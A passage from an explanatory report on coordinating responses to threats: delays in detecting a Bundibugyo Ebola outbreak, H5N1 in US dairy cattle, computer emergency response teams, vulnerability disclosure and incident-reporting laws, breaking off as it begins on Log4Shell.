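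Uganda's task was much easier, though, because it began with a few infected travellers, whereas Congo had hundreds of suspected patients in a war zone. Kenya and then Nigeria each reported an imported case in October, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Kenya confirms first imported Bundibugyo virus disease case; WHO supports control efforts* (2026) and *Nigeria confirms imported case of Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease* (2026). By mid-November both had begun their own 42-day countdowns. Health workers in all three countries knew which virus to look for, unlike those in Bunia in April.

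### Did American aid cuts delay detection?

The United States had long paid for much of Congo's preparation against Ebola. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the government's main foreign aid agency. According to del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues, USAID's funding for Congo fell from about $1.2 billion in the 2024 financial year to about $715 million in the next, and only $67 million of that came in the final quarter. These sums cover all kinds of aid, so they do not show how much funding Congo lost for disease surveillance.

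Former staff point to specific services that disappeared. Ana Bodipo-Mbuyamba, who ran USAID's health office in Congo until 2023, told NPR that the agency had trained health workers to store and ship samples, and had once helped pay for a plane to carry some samples from remote parts of Ituri to Goma. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, cut its work in Ituri from five health zones to two. Both accounts appear in Michigan Public's *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak* (2026).

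The State Department told NPR it was "false to claim" that the changes had harmed America's ability to respond to Ebola. It said moving USAID's health work into one of its own bureaus had made that work "more aligned and effective". The American government has deployed more than $370 million since the declaration and promised another $500 million by July. But the statement and the spending both concern the response, while the critics' main charge is that the cuts delayed detection.

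Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues support that charge by comparing the epidemic with Congo's Bundibugyo outbreak of 2012, which ended after 59 cases. They call the comparison as close to a controlled experiment as epidemics tend to offer, because the virus and country were the same but the aid had gone by the later one. They acknowledge that the timing does not prove that the cuts caused the delay.

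The comparison is weaker than it looks. As WHO's comparison of the delays showed, the virus also spread unrecognised for weeks in 2012, when American funding was still in place, and laboratory confirmation took longer then than in 2026. The 2012 outbreak was also centred on the town of Isiro, while the 2026 outbreak struck the mining towns and displacement camps of Ituri. Location may therefore explain more of the difference in size than speed of detection does.

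Another case counts against blaming the cuts alone. In late 2025, after the cuts took effect, Congo quickly contained an outbreak of the Zaire species in Kasaï province. The Rift Valley Dispatch's *This Ebola Outbreak Is a Nightmare. Are Aid Cuts to Blame?* calls that response close to the best possible, but notes that the affected communities were isolated and a vaccine existed.

The newsletter also interviewed Katharina Hauck, a health economist at Imperial College London. She thought the money pledged by then was substantial but far less than containment would eventually need. She also saw a lack of community cooperation as a serious obstacle. She was surprised that nobody had noticed the outbreak sooner, and pointed out that USAID's local partners, who might have done so, had lost their funding.

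Kapila looked for data on how much each cause contributed and concluded that it was impossible to calculate. He found stronger evidence for blaming the aid cuts than for blaming conflict. One study of the Ebola epidemic that began in 2018 found that violence had seriously disrupted the response, but another found no significant short-term link between the number of clashes and the virus's rate of spread.

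The cuts could not have caused the Bunia laboratory to use a test for the wrong species, since that was already the standard test, and they did not put Goma's laboratory under rebel control. They are more likely to have mattered before the test, when someone had to notice a cluster of deaths, and after it, when someone had to get cold samples to Kinshasa. Nobody has shown how many days the cuts added to the delay. Think Global Health also suggests that it would arguably be more alarming if every agency had been working at full strength and still missed the virus for weeks.

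### Why visiting experts need local staff

A few visiting specialists can be enough when an outbreak is small and local health workers can do the rest. In Isiro in 2012, CDC set up a field laboratory within days, Canada's public health agency sent epidemiologists, Ugandan virologists brought their knowledge of the virus, and MSF treated the patients. Such skills are rare, and it would make little sense for every country to keep all of them in reserve.

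If one contact tracer can visit ten people a day, the 26,850 contacts listed in Ituri on 26 August required about 2,700 tracers, almost three-quarters of the number of responders GOARN had sent anywhere in 25 years. Tracers also have to speak local languages and persuade frightened families to let them in every day for three weeks, which a visitor on a six-week contract can rarely do.

The Ebola epidemic of 2018 to 2020 in the same part of Congo needed a similar mix of staff. WHO sent more than 1,500 international staff, who worked with an estimated 16,000 local people. Responders also gave an effective vaccine to more than 300,000 people. Even so, the epidemic lasted almost two years, and attacks killed or injured nearly 100 health workers. A government can invite foreign experts into the country, but it cannot guarantee their safety in areas it does not control.

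GOARN now tries to send only the specialists a country lacks, and it trains national teams between emergencies. Its first major Ebola deployment was to Gulu, in northern Uganda, in October 2000. Mike Ryan, one of the first responders there and later head of WHO's emergencies programme, returned to Uganda for another Ebola outbreak in 2025. He found the health ministry leading the work, with WHO and GOARN supporting it.

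## Working across agencies: bird flu in United States dairy cattle in 2024

The bird flu virus H5N1 spread among American dairy cows for about four months before anyone identified it. Uganda's health ministry had led that country's response to Ebola, but in the United States responsibility was divided among three agencies, one for the cows, one for sick people and one for the milk. All three needed help from state governments and farm owners.

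H5N1 has circulated in birds since 1996 and sometimes infects people who handle them. By 2024 doctors had diagnosed it in about 900 people worldwide, about half of whom died. Most human infections linked to American cows have been mild. The main worry is that the virus could adapt to spread from person to person, and every infected mammal gives it more chances to adapt.

### Who could act on a farm

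Five groups each controlled part of the response:

- The Department of Agriculture (USDA) was responsible for livestock. It could restrict the movement of animals between states and take steps to detect, control or eradicate their diseases.
- CDC was responsible for human disease. It could confirm infections and advise doctors, but it normally joined an investigation inside a state only at the state's invitation.
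- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was responsible for the safety of milk on sale.
- State agriculture and health departments could quarantine farms, restrict cattle arriving from other states and investigate human cases.
- Farm owners decided, in practice, who came onto their land.

The owners' control mattered most for human cases. *How America Lost Control of the Bird Flu*, a KFF Health News investigation based on nearly 70 interviews and hundreds of county emails, found that health officials depended on owners for access even when they knew a herd was infected.

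### Where the time went

Nguyen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), a team that included many USDA scientists, compared virus genomes to estimate when the virus entered cattle. In *Emergence and interstate spread of highly pathogenic avian influenza A(H5N1)*, they concluded that it had jumped once from wild birds. The viruses sampled from cows shared an ancestor that probably existed around 10 November 2023, with a likely range from 4 October 2023 to 22 January 2024. Pekar, Gangavarapu and colleagues, in *The emergence and molecular evolution of H5N1 influenza viruses*, also date the jump to late 2023.

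Farmers in northern Texas noticed sick cows around the start of February. Sensor collars on many of the animals showed that a cow could seem healthy and then stop digesting its food four hours later. Its milk then dried up. Tests for the usual cattle diseases found nothing, and on 7 March the head of the state dairy farmers' association called the Texas Animal Health Commission.

The commission brought together experts in animal and human health, but they did not test the cows for H5N1 because nobody expected cows to have it. Scientific American's *How Bird Flu Slipped Past High-Tech Texas Dairy Farmers* describes two clues they had. Dead birds on the farms had tested positive, but so had birds all over the country. There were also rumours of sick farm workers, but it was flu season and hospitals reported nothing unusual.

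The deaths of several cats on affected farms finally led investigators to the virus. The cats tested positive for H5N1, and *Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5N1) Clade 2.3.4.4b Virus Infection* reports fatal infections in cats that had drunk raw milk from sick cows. Laboratories then tested samples from the cows. On 20 March, they found influenza A, the broad group of viruses that includes H5N1, in milk. Two days later, researchers at Iowa State University telephoned Texas to report evidence of H5N1 in udder tissue.

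The table uses 1 February for the first sick cows, since accounts range from late January to early February.

| Step | Dates | Delay | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump into cattle to first sick cows noticed | About 10 November 2023 to 1 February 2024 | 83 days | No agency was routinely testing cattle for influenza |
| Sick cows to call to the state | About 1 February to 7 March | 35 days | Farmers and their vets |
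| Call to laboratory finding | 7 to 22 March | 15 days | The state commission and veterinary laboratories |
| Finding to public announcement | 22 to 25 March | 3 days | The laboratories and USDA |
| Announcement to first linked human case | 25 March to 1 April | 7 days | The Texas health department and CDC |
| Announcement to viral fragments in shop milk | 25 March to 23 April | 29 days | FDA |
| Announcement to compulsory tests before interstate movement | 25 March to 29 April | 35 days | USDA |
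| Announcement to order for national milk testing | 25 March to 6 December | 256 days | USDA |

The first delay is the least certain and could be from 10 to 120 days. On the central estimate, 118 of the 136 days between the jump and the announcement passed before the farmers' association called the state. The farmers had no diagnosis to report, and no laboratory was testing healthy-looking cows for influenza, so poor coordination between agencies cannot explain that part of the delay.

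The agencies had more control over what happened after 25 March. Federal rules already barred infected animals from crossing state lines, but owners did not have to test their cows, and many infected cows looked well. Farm records studied by Nguyen and colleagues show that apparently healthy cattle went from a Texas herd to Michigan and Ohio, and some later tested positive. At least 22 states restricted imports of dairy cattle before USDA acted, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's report *USDA requires HPAI testing for lactating dairy cattle before movement*.

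By 24 April, USDA had confirmed the virus in 33 herds in eight states. That day its animal health service, APHIS, issued the *Federal Order Requiring Testing for and Reporting of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024). From 29 April, a lactating cow needed a negative test before it could move to another state. Laboratories also had to report positive results to USDA. But the order did not require owners to test cows that stayed in their own state.

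Health agencies were able to move quickly once they had a patient. The first patient linked to the cattle outbreak, a Texas dairy worker, had only an inflamed eye. *Outbreak of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5N1) Viruses in U.S. Dairy Cattle* reports that the worker received an antiviral drug and recovered, and that everyone in the household took the drug as a precaution. About 20 people with symptoms had agreed to give samples. Nguyen and colleagues later found that the worker's virus fell outside the family of viruses from the sampled cows, most likely because nobody had sampled the herds or people in between.

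### Why farmers and workers avoided tests

Farmers could lose money by testing their herds. A positive result barred the infected cattle from interstate travel for 30 days, and many farms send pregnant cows to other states to calve or graze. Farmers also feared that dairies would stop buying their milk. Jamie Jonker, the chief scientist of the National Milk Producers Federation, told KFF Health News that he knew of no farm to which this had happened, but the fear was enough to discourage testing. Governments that hide outbreaks similarly expect to be worse off if they report them.

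Farmers gained little by reporting sick cows. No vaccine was approved for cows, most sick cows recovered, and the herd would lose about a fifth of its milk production whether or not anyone reported the illness. USDA offered compensation for lost milk in May, but many farmers still declined to test. A Texas official recalled that when the April order came out, some producers said, "I'm going to quit testing."

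Workers had their own reasons to avoid tests. A positive result could mean unpaid days at home, a medical bill or a lost job, and many workers were in the country without authorisation or on visas tied to their employer. Advocates asked CDC to cover these risks, but workers who took a test received only $75. Many dairy workers told KFF Health News they had never heard of bird flu.

Emails from Weld County, Colorado, show how much this restricted the monitoring of workers. Health workers were monitoring about 1,250 people at 26 of the county's 38 dairies with active outbreaks. Nine owners had refused and three had not replied, so nobody was checking the workers at almost a third of the dairies. One owner, who had an inflamed eye himself, would not send workers to a clinic because they were too busy.

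In May 2024 two indoor cats in Michigan tested positive for the virus, and state and local health officials learned that both owners worked in the dairy industry. One owner transported raw milk and had been splashed in the face with it. Both owners declined to be tested, according to *Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5N1) Virus Infection of Indoor Domestic Cats*. In another study, blood tests showed that eight dairy workers, 7% of those examined, had antibodies from undiagnosed infections.

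### Two departments and no one in charge

USDA and state agriculture departments have to protect animal health and keep the food market stable and productive, while CDC and state health departments have to protect people. *The United States Needs to Step Up Its Response to Bird Flu* (Simoneau, Hirshfield and Speer, 2024) links tensions between the agencies to these different duties. For instance, restricting cattle would help contain the virus, but it would disrupt milk production, and USDA might lose farmers' cooperation.

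Agriculture agencies led the response, although federal officials presented themselves as united in public. Weld County's public health director wrote that Colorado was treating the outbreak mainly as an agricultural issue, "rightly so", with public health second. A county health department therefore had to learn from agriculture officials which herds were infected and then ask each owner for permission to see the workers.

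The dangers of this arrangement became clear in July 2024, when the virus spread from Colorado dairies to poultry farms. Two poultry companies employed about 650 temporary workers to kill the infected flocks, which protected other farms but exposed hundreds of them to the virus. Many worked without goggles, masks or gloves, and nine had caught the virus by the time the state health department asked whether anyone felt ill.

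Outside scientists had trouble following the outbreak because USDA released virus sequences without collection dates or locations. They could see that two viruses were related, but not exactly when or how one had travelled from Texas to another state. *Nextstrain automates real-time phylodynamic analysis of open data* reports that the department's laboratory also published raw sequence data an average of 41 days before the assembled genomes.

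Researchers at Scripps Research in California reduced that delay by writing software to assemble the genomes themselves. They could not recover the missing dates and places, which only USDA and the states had. Withholding a farm's location may reassure its owner, but researchers could have learned much more from a date and a state, which would not have identified the farm.

Simoneau and colleagues called for White House leadership to settle the disputes between agencies. No agency could both order tests of cows and require farms to let health workers examine their staff. The agriculture secretary, who could restrict cattle, had no direct responsibility for workers with symptoms such as sore eyes. The CDC director could advise those workers but had no authority over the cattle.

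### USDA's defence and the limits of state power

USDA denied that it had been slow. Will Clement, an adviser at the department, told KFF Health News that it had worked "swiftly and diligently" since learning of the virus in cattle, and had begun funding animal health laboratories in April. A senior official, Eric Deeble, described the response that summer as adequate. The department paid for tests, and it issued the April order without the usual public consultation because further delay could have helped the virus spread.

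This defence has some merit, but it does not explain why national milk testing took more than eight months to begin. Scientists had rarely found influenza A in cattle, and in March nobody knew how the virus moved between cows. Heavy-handed rules can also lead people to hide outbreaks. Jeremy Farrar, then WHO's chief scientist, recalled that Vietnamese farmers had responded to bird flu controls in the early 2000s by moving poultry at night and bribing inspectors.

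Another view is that closer cooperation among federal agencies would have changed little, because the states hold most of the power over farms and patients. When federal officials considered visiting Texas farms, including some whose cattle had recovered, the state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, advised against it. Local officials also hesitated to use the powers they had. Jennifer Morse, medical director for 19 rural Michigan counties, said that after the backlash over COVID-19, pressuring residents "will not go well".

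State powers limited the search for human cases more than they limited the testing of cows. CDC could not send its own staff from farm to farm, and no federal agency could make workers take a test. But the law that USDA cited in April allowed measures to detect livestock disease anywhere in the country, and the department needed no new law to order national milk testing in December. It could have ordered the testing months earlier, though it would still have needed the states to collect many of the samples.

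### Testing milk in bulk

Milk testing avoids much of the problem of reluctant farmers. Infected cows shed large amounts of virus in their milk. Farms pool the milk of many cows in tanks, and lorries take it to a dairy plant, where it goes into larger tanks called silos. Officials can test milk from a silo without waiting for a farmer to report anything. If the sample is positive, they test milk from the farms that supplied the silo until they find the infected herd.

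Pooling milk dilutes the virus, but the laboratory test, PCR, can still detect it after considerable dilution. If 10 of a farm's 1,000 cows are infected and every cow gives the same amount of milk, the virus is about a hundred times less concentrated in the tank than in the infected cows' milk. PCR roughly doubles the genetic material in each cycle, so seven more cycles multiply it by about 128, which is enough to make up for the dilution.

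In late April 2024 several groups found fragments of the bird flu virus in pasteurised milk from shops across the United States. The milk was safe because pasteurisation inactivates the virus. But *Screening of retail milk in Ontario* explains that the fragments pointed to many more infected herds than farmers had reported. Anyone could buy and test a carton without a farm owner's permission.

Colorado then tested milk on its farms, and its experience helped shape the national programme. Under the order of 6 December 2024, farms, transporters and dairy plants had to provide raw milk on request, and owners of infected herds had to share information for tracing. APHIS describes the programme as mandatory, although each state can decide how to arrange the sampling.

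The programme soon found infections that farmers might have missed. In early 2025 it detected new jumps of the virus from wildlife to cattle in Nevada and Arizona. In December 2025 it found an infected herd in Wisconsin with no visible illness and no fall in milk production, so even an honest and attentive farmer would have had nothing to report. The cows had probably caught the virus several weeks earlier, according to *Isolation and characterization of a clade 2.3.4.4b genotype D1.1 H5N1 virus*.

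In Oregon, the animal and human sides of the response worked as they should, and milk testing led quickly to care for workers. The state tests milk from its dairies every week, and in November 2026 it found its first infected herd. Officials quarantined the farm, gave workers protective equipment and told them which symptoms to report. One worker became mildly ill and received antiviral treatment early, according to OPB's *Oregon reports its first human case of avian flu linked to dairy* (2026).

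Washington State fared worse. It had run more than 7,000 tests over two years without finding the virus, according to a state announcement reproduced in Avian Flu Diary's *WSDA* (2026). USDA confirmed the first two infected herds on 8 October 2026, after their cows fell ill. By 30 October the state had 40 infected herds. The earlier results may all have been correct, since a herd can become infected after testing negative.

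USDA believes the virus probably reached Washington with cattle from Idaho, which its 2024 order was meant to prevent. The veterinary blogger Hogvet51 (2026), in *Current U.S. H5N1 Dairy Outbreak Review*, quotes the department's statement and suggests that infected cows may sometimes test negative before they travel. The virus can also spread by other routes. Oregon's virus was related to Washington's, but the state veterinarian found no sign that cows had moved between the two areas and suspected that muddy boots, a vehicle or dirty equipment had carried it.

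### The outbreak in late 2026

The number of herds that have had the virus at some point has grown as follows:

| Date | Herds | States |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | 33 | 8 |
| December 2024 | At least 875 | 16 |
| 4 March 2025 | At least 989 | 17 |
| November 2026 | More than 1,200 | 22 |

The first two figures come from APHIS and KFF Health News, the third from *Phylogenetic analysis of H5N1 influenza viruses isolated from dairy cattle in Texas* and the last from Hassanein (2026), in *New bird flu cases appear in dairy herds*. Testing changed over this period, so the figures do not show exactly how fast the virus spread. Most of the known infections date from 2024, but at least 146 more date from 2026, and 51 herds tested positive in one 30-day period that autumn.

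By mid-November 2026, CDC had counted 74 human cases and three deaths since 2024. Three of the people infected that autumn worked on dairy farms in Yakima County, Washington, and one of them died. That was the first reported death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings, according to WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026). The United States notified WHO of all three cases through its IHR focal point, although it had declared its withdrawal from WHO complete in January 2026. Investigators have found no evidence of spread between people.

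The true number of human infections is probably higher. The United Farm Workers union said many more dairy workers in the Yakima Valley were ill, with symptoms ranging from inflamed eyes to high fever. Some avoided tests because they could not miss work, and others feared that disobeying an employer could lead to trouble with immigration officers, according to CIDRAP's *Oregon logs its first H5N1 case in cows*. Health workers can use milk testing to find which farms to visit, but people on those farms still have to trust the health workers enough to take a test.

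Public records also remained inconsistent. James (2026) reported in *First US bird flu death in a year* that in early November, Yakima County's website listed three confirmed human cases while the state health department's table listed one. The state table may have been out of date, but anyone who relied on it would have missed two of the three cases.

State agriculture officials and veterinarians now want vaccines for cows. In a letter to USDA on 6 November, they warned that the virus could become permanently established in dairy cattle and keep spreading to poultry. Cows that recover can catch the virus again because their immunity is short-lived. USDA supports vaccination, and several vaccines are in field trials or awaiting approval for emergency use.

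## Coordinating without command: computer emergency response teams

Nobody is in charge of the internet's defences. Each company, university and ministry runs its own computers, and most computer emergency response teams (CERTs) cannot order outsiders to install a patch or disconnect a server. The teams receive reports, work out who needs to know and persuade those people to act.

### The Morris worm and the first teams

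On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the internet. It broke in through flaws in common software and by guessing passwords. Morris had designed it to check whether a computer already had a copy, but to install another anyway one time in seven, in case administrators tried to fool the check. The copies piled up until machines could do little but run them. A common estimate, which began as a rough guess, is that the program reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet.

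Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and other universities soon found ways to stop the worm, but they had trouble distributing them. Many sites had disconnected from the network for safety and so could not receive the email that carried the fixes. A friend of Morris anonymously posted instructions for stopping the worm, but they arrived too late because the network was clogged. Administrators telephoned people they knew, but those without contacts did not know whom to call or whether a stranger's patch was safe to install.

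Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up a coordination centre that people could call at any hour. It became known as CERT/CC. Other organisations formed their own teams, but when a worm struck NASA in October 1989, the teams, too, had trouble reaching one another. They founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1990.

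FIRST now has more than 837 member teams in 115 countries, according to SecurityBrief Asia. They include national teams and those of companies such as Google, Airbus and Samsung (Lagonsin, 2026). An applicant normally needs existing members to vouch for it. Carnegie Mellon still brings the national teams together once a year, most recently in Denver, where Montenegro's Cybersecurity Agency (2026) took part.

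### How a team handles an incident

NIST, the United States standards institute, publishes a widely used guide to incident response, and American guidance for AI incidents has since built on it. The 2012 edition described a cycle of preparation, detection, containment and recovery, and review. This cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and teams usually dealt with them within a day or two. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) write in the current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, that recovery now often takes weeks or months. They treat response as part of an organisation's everyday management, and leave out detailed technical instructions because these go out of date too quickly.

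Suppose a national CERT phones a pump manufacturer to say that one of the company's servers is contacting an address used by a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment. The company's incident handlers treat this *report* as a signal and begin *triage* by checking the server's records and working out what else the intruder could reach. They can start before any files are locked because NIST's definition of an incident includes an imminent threat.

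*Containment* means limiting the damage, here by disconnecting the server and changing stolen passwords. If the server also controls the production line, the company's leaders may have to decide whether to disconnect it. Nelson and colleagues therefore advise organisations to decide in advance who has the authority to shut systems down.

The handlers also need *evidence* of how the intruder got in. Switching a computer off erases its working memory, which may hold the only trace of the malicious program, so they try to copy the memory first. If the machine is still connected, copying gives the intruder more time. For *recovery*, the handlers then rebuild the server from clean backups and close the route the intruder used. If they restore the files but miss a stolen password, the gang can return.

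In the *review*, the company looks for the underlying cause and changes its defences. Nelson and colleagues recommend sharing lessons as soon as someone learns them. If the manufacturer sends the malicious program to the national CERT on Saturday, the CERT can warn other companies before the gang reaches them.

### Labels that limit sharing

The manufacturer may want other companies to have the warning without learning who the victim was. Teams handle this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST maintains. The sender chooses one:

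| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the sender gives it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The company could mark its full account red and the gang's address green. The labels are a convention without legal force, and the usual penalty for ignoring one is that people stop sharing. Cautious senders can choose too strict a label. An analyst who hears of an attack under TLP:RED is not allowed to pass the details to the colleague who runs the firewall.

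### Disclosing a flaw before anyone has fixed it

A person who finds a new software flaw has a similar problem, since a public warning would reach attackers as well as users. Most professional researchers follow *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company or volunteers who maintain the software.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw and starts work on a patch, and a deadline starts to run. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days from its first report to the vendor. Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters, allows 90.
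3. If the flaw affects many vendors, or the vendor does not answer, a coordinator such as CERT/CC contacts everyone concerned and proposes a common date.
4. The vendor releases the patch, and the finder or coordinator publishes an account of the flaw, usually with its CVE identifier. If the deadline passes without a patch, they may publish anyway.

When a vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero usually withholds technical details for another 30 days so that users can install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, it gives the vendor only seven days to fix it.

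The coordinator matters most when one vendor's patch would expose all the others. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Attackers could have used it to send people to fake sites. Sixteen experts met at Microsoft's headquarters in March, and several major vendors released patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the details for 30 days, but they became public after 13, before everyone had installed the patches.

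Without a deadline, a vendor can leave a flaw unfixed for years while its customers bear the risk. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Deadlines probably helped, though these were mostly large companies that were also improving their security for other reasons. Publishing a flaw also lets users protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty feature.

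Vendors object to a fixed period because some flaws take longer to fix than others. A web company can change its own servers in hours, while the maker of a heart monitor may have to test a patch for months. In January 2015 Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google's strictness made its deadline credible, but Microsoft's customers were exposed for those two days. CERT/CC keeps more freedom to change the date in unusual cases.

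The surge of flaws found with AI in 2026 strains both conventions. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a free program can fix five flaws a week, and someone with an AI tool reports 200 in one day. After 90 days the volunteers will have fixed about 64, and the finder will be free to publish the other 136. With a 45-day deadline, about 168 would still be unfixed. The finder could report the flaws gradually, starting with the most serious, but then the volunteers wouldn't know about the ones not yet reported.

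Longer deadlines would give maintainers more time, but they help only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. In 2017 researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders would discover about 6% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. That estimate predates AI tools that many people can point at the same code, so the rate is probably higher now. The 30 days after a patch are also more dangerous when attackers use AI to compare the old and new code. Finders could relieve some of the pressure by sending a tested patch with each report, since the shortage is now of people to fix flaws, not to find them.

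### Why companies cooperate, and when they hide

Companies report problems to a CERT partly because they get help in return. A national team may recognise the attacker, know a fix or have a contact at the foreign company whose server the attacker is using. Confidentiality also matters, since a victim that expected its report to reach customers or regulators would call its lawyers first. And people share more readily with someone they have met. Chris Gibson, who runs FIRST, told SecurityBrief Asia that the organisations that recover fastest have "trusted networks already in place". Gibson has an interest in saying so, because FIRST exists to build such networks, but the administrators of 1988 would have agreed.

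A 2015 American law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, was also meant to make sharing safer by protecting companies from some lawsuits when they voluntarily give the government information about threats. It expired on 1 October 2025, and Congress revived it six weeks later, but only until the end of January 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators were asking for a ten-year renewal, as Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*.

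These incentives are weakest when a breach is embarrassing and the company thinks it can keep it secret. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber passengers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000, recorded the payment as a reward for finding a flaw, and told the public a year later. Like a government that hides an outbreak, Uber could avoid the consequences of disclosure only if nobody talked. A court later convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

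### Laws that compel reports

Two attacks persuaded Congress that voluntary reporting was not enough, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In 2020 investigators found that Russian spies had entered government networks through software from SolarWinds, and in 2021 ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major American fuel pipeline. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which required CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to write a rule making companies in critical sectors report serious incidents.

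More than four years later, the rule is still not in force. CISA published a draft in April 2024, then missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and a later target of September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, and that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA at that time. CISA has not published the final text, so companies do not know how much it differs from the draft, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

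Companies had objected that the draft covered too many of them, overlapped with other reporting rules and required them to disclose sensitive information. They also warned that its broad definition of an incident would flood CISA with minor reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. That last objection is partly self-interested, but thousands of trivial reports would cause a CISA analyst the same problem as thousands of false alarms.

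The European Union has moved faster. Its NIS2 directive covers organisations in important sectors such as energy, transport and health, and its Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices. The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Law | What to report | First report | Fuller report | Final report |
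|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Serious incidents; ransom payments | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes an incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Updates as the company learns more | None with a fixed date |
| NIS2 | Significant incidents | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws that attackers are using; severe incidents affecting a product's security | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw; one month for an incident |

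The European reporting deadlines run from when the organisation becomes aware of the problem. An early warning can be brief, which suits a team that is still trying to contain an attack. Unlike the International Health Regulations, NIS2 also has penalties (European Union, 2022). Governments must set maximum fines for the most important organisations of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They can also inspect those organisations and, if orders have no effect, seek a temporary ban on their chief executives.

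The Cyber Resilience Act's compulsory reports create a new risk, because a manufacturer may have to describe a flaw before fixing it. The report goes to a national response team and ENISA at the same time, and anyone who broke into the reporting system would find a list of flaws to exploit. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the European Commission set out in December 2025 when a national team may delay passing a report to other countries.

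A victim may have to report one attack under several laws while still fighting it. The European Commission had proposed a single European entry point for these reports. In October 2026 the member states backed one entry point per country instead, and they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

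### Learning from other people's breaches

A report filed within 72 hours rarely explains why an attack succeeded. The victim may find out months later, but its lawyers often keep the findings confidential because customers could use them in court. Other organisations then repeat the same mistakes.

Aviation has a better system. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, can compel companies to hand over evidence, and publishes what it finds. It does not assign legal blame, and courts may not use its conclusions about the cause in lawsuits for damages. Pilots and mechanics can also report near misses confidentially to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names and offers some protection from penalties.

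In 2021, President Joe Biden created a partial equivalent for computing, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board, made up of officials and industry experts, could not compel anyone to give evidence. *Research Questions*, part of a workshop report on a possible cyber accident investigator, argued that the board lacked the powers needed for adversarial reviews of companies and recommended starting with failures at federal agencies.

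The board achieved more than one would expect from that argument. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service. In its April 2024 report, the board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also said that Microsoft had left an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for months, until the board had asked about it repeatedly. But Microsoft cooperated with the inquiry voluntarily, and a company with less government business might have refused.

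The board's dependence on the government proved a greater weakness. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members, along with those of other advisory committees, before they had finished investigating how Chinese hackers entered American telephone networks. Congress set up the aviation board as an independent agency, so a department cannot end its inquiries by dismissing its members.

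Legal independence would not remove every difficulty. Attackers, unlike storms, may learn from a detailed account of a breach. Breach investigators also have far more incidents to choose from than accident investigators do. *Research Questions* asks whether a board with one person-year of labor should carry out four three-month inquiries or one year-long inquiry. The short inquiries would reveal common mistakes sooner, while the long one might uncover a cause that several companies share.

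Near misses are harder to define in computing than in aviation. Two pilots know that their aircraft did not collide, but a company that blocks one intruder may not know that another got in. NIS2 lets organisations report near misses voluntarily and bars governments from imposing extra duties on them for doing so. Even so, *Research Questions* suggests that a company may stay silent because, if it later discovers a real breach, its near-miss report will be a dated record of what it overlooked.

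## Naming and ranking software flaws: the vulnerability databases

A warning about a software flaw is useful only if its readers can tell which flaw it concerns, and in the 1990s they often couldn't. A flaw in phf, a phone-book program supplied with early web servers, let attackers run commands on the server. CERT/CC filed it under "cgi_example_code", the scanner company Internet Security Systems called it "http-cgi-phf" and Cisco called it "WWW phf attack". An administrator with two scanning tools could not easily tell whether the tools had found two flaws or the same one twice.

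David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE proposed a common list in January 1999. MITRE published the first version of CVE that September with 321 entries, and the phf flaw became CVE-1999-0067. Each entry had little more than a number, a short description and some references, so companies could keep their own competing databases and add the shared number to each record.

### How Log4Shell went through the system

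Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to keep a record of their activity. In 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security researcher at Alibaba, found that an attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. The flaw became known as Log4Shell, and it went through these steps:

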